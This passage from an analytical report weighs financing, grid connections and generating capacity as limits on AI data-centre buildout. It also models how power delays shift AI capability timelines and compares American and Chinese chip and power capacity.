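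About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The investors who provided the other $4.5 billion have no such protection, get repaid last and charge 8.5% interest. Most of the protected investors charge 5.75%.

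Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres with 1,428 MW of IT power at five sites. Developers own the buildings and rent them to the cloud company Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google covers some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI points out that the developers bring power connections, completed grid studies and permits as well as land. Three of the five developers, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, began as bitcoin miners, whose business depends on access to cheap electricity.

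Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. The case supports that conclusion for a fast-growing AI company backed by Google and Broadcom. But this project found funding, so it can't show how many others failed to. Smaller companies see financing as a bigger constraint. In its account of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. All three are cloud companies that have to raise large sums to build.

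The largest companies may also reach a financial limit later. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings or raise outside money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers will spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that speeding up the whole buildout, which already costs nearly $1 trillion a year, would require dramatic economic changes.

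### The case that power is the main brake

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Ansar and colleagues agree that money isn't the problem, but they consider the limit to be "the real-world build rate". That rate depends on permits, equipment, labour and grid connections, and they think grid connections are perhaps the worst bottleneck, so their argument supports construction as well as electricity as the limit. They don't expect transformer supply to improve meaningfully, or waits for grid connections to shorten, until 2027–2028.

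McKinsey's *Powering AI* calculates a national shortage of generating capacity. The consultancy, which advises power companies, counts about 40 GW of spare capacity and 100 GW that developers have committed to build by 2030. It then subtracts 50–75 GW of old coal and gas plants that will probably close:

40 + 100 − (50 to 75) = 65 to 90 GW available for growth

Demand would grow by about 120 GW, which leaves a gap of 30–55 GW. If demand grew by 90 GW instead, the gap would be between zero and 25 GW. The gap would also shrink if the plants that McKinsey expects to close stayed open, and McKinsey notes that utilities are already extending the lives of some.

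Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the obstacle is connecting to the grid rather than a shortage of generation, and that electricity markets are good at attracting new plants. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. But so much solar power now arrives at midday that the 1 p.m. power price fell from 93% of the day's peak price in 2020 to 39% in 2025. Data centres also run all night, so they would need batteries or other plants as well as solar.

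Epoch AI notes that AI accounts for only a few percent of American electricity use, less than lighting. Grids have to meet demand in the most extreme hours of the year, so they have spare capacity in most others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America may not need massive energy build-out* cites a Duke University estimate that American grids could soon connect about 100 GW of new load without more power plants or lines, if the new customers cut their use in the tightest hours. McKinsey says that data centre operators have shown little willingness to do so, because the computing is worth far more than the electricity. They may change their minds if the alternative is to wait for years, and such terms have already been imposed on the CyrusOne campus in Texas.

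### The case that companies will pay their way round it

Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because it costs little compared with the chips it runs. In Anthropic's deals, the debt comes to roughly $34.5 billion for a gigawatt of TPUs and $10.6 billion for a gigawatt of buildings. SemiAnalysis puts a complete on-site power plant at about $5 billion. If high demand doubled the price of the plant, the total for all three would rise 10%, from about $50 billion to $55 billion.

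Electricity is also a small part of the running cost. Using a gigawatt all year costs $876 million at $100 per megawatt-hour, which is a fairly high price, while Thomas estimates that a gigawatt earns $10–12 billion in that time. A developer could pay several times the normal price for power and still gain overall if it arrived a year sooner.

Companies buy engines and fuel cells because power can be cheap relative to chips, but it can still be the last thing to arrive. Money can move a developer up a manufacturer's queue, but it doesn't always secure government approval. State officials refused to let Project Jupiter's pipeline cross public land, although Oracle and OpenAI could afford to build it.

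Knuhtsen and colleagues find that credible projects due in 2026 are mostly on schedule because experienced developers have learned to avoid grid delays. Some buy land that already has a grid connection. Others pay for additions to the grid. For example, Meta is covering the full cost of building and running a dedicated power plant owned by the utility Entergy, and Oracle is supplying batteries to the Michigan utility DTE to support its load.

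Whether projects are on time is a weak test of whether power limits AI training. SemiAnalysis usually requires a definite source of power before it counts a project as credible, so a company that couldn't find any would have no project on the list to run late. Developers might have built far more if grid connections had been easy to get. That would reconcile the finding with the warning from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues that the grid can't keep up, because developers would mostly be delivering plans they had already limited to the power they could find.

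### Power in forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, compared limits from power, chip production, training data and the time signals take to move between chips, and found that power and chips were the tightest. It estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The study projected that a single campus might have 1–5 GW by 2030.

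A year later Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund, forecast how much power the largest training runs would need. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) put it at 1–2 GW in 2028 and at least 4 GW in 2030. Pilz and colleagues projected a higher figure for 2030, 9 GW. They thought companies could probably get the chips and the money for such a machine, but doubted that one site could get the power.

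Construction has since been faster than the lower forecasts required. Colossus 2's 1,246 MW of IT power in November 2026 corresponds to about 1.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. A site big enough for EPRI's 2028 run therefore exists two years early, though xAI shares it with Anthropic and may never use all of it for one model. Reaching 4 GW by late 2030 would take growth of only 1.2 times a year, which is below even the slow trend of 1.5 times a year that Epoch AI fitted to its projected sites.

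The 2024 forecast of training compute, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is harder to meet. It is 30 times the 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of the notional 8-bit run at Colossus 2 in August 2026. If site compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a run of the same length would reach the forecast level in mid-2029. If it grows 2.1-fold a year, as the slow trend for power implies, that would happen in early 2031. At 16-bit precision, the dates become early 2030 and early 2032. Slower growth in power could therefore determine whether a single campus reaches the forecast level within the decade.

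Several campuses working together might still reach it in time. In October 2025 Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW training run spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, since a single site is simpler as long as it can get enough power.

### How far a delay would move AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability often start from the growth of computing capacity. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, compares countries by their share of that capacity. In its *Why America Wins*, the leading American company has 15–20% of the world's AI compute in 2026–2027 and a centralised Chinese project has 10%. A power delay would affect that comparison only by changing how much compute is in use. A LessWrong commenter, replying to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, expects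 power to become a more serious problem for the US after 2030, later than many of the milestones in such forecasts.

A simple model shows how much a delay could matter. Assume that a milestone requires a fixed amount of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Let *c* be the continuous growth rate of training compute and *m* that of the methods. If all compute arrives *s* months late and the methods keep improving on schedule, the milestone moves by:

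shift = s × c / (c + m)

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so *c* is 1.61. If we assume for illustration that better methods triple efficiency each year, *m* is 1.10. A six-month delay then moves the milestone back by 3.6 months, because better methods make up the other 2.4.

| What arrives six months late | Shift in the milestone |
|---|---|
| Power only, with the newest chips installed when it arrives | 1.8 months |
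| All training compute | 3.6 months |
| Training compute and all improvements in methods | 6 months |

The last row matters because researchers need chips to test new methods. Late power would also slow their experiments, unless the company moved chips from other work. In this model, a constant delay can postpone the milestone by no more than the length of the delay.

Delays that keep getting longer do more harm. If annual growth in power fell from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold, as in the slow trend, and nothing else changed, a milestone two years away would arrive four or five months late, and one four years away would arrive about nine months late. Both estimates assume that AI capability depends only on effective compute. The delays would be longer if slower experiments also held back improvements in methods.

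OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 for safety reasons, so a slower year for training is not by itself evidence that electricity is limiting it.

### China

China has added far more generating capacity than the United States but has far fewer advanced chips. China added 355 GW in 2023 and the United States added 29 GW, according to the technology writer Azeem Azhar, who cites the energy think tank Ember. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

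American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, and its leading domestic maker, Huawei, is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and get nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that NVIDIA's output of computing power will be roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 NVIDIA should have 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of NVIDIA's.

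Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same computing capacity. Its Horinger campus has 170 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has about 1,190 per megawatt, so Huawei needs about two and a half times as much power. That would be a serious handicap on a crowded American grid, but it matters less in China, which adds so much generation.

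More chips alone would probably raise China's computing capacity. According to CFR, if the United States exported three million H200s, an older NVIDIA chip, to China in 2026, they would provide more AI computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. At 700 W per chip, and with the overhead Epoch AI uses for H100 servers, they would need about 3.8 GW of IT power. That is around 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2023, although much of that capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum.
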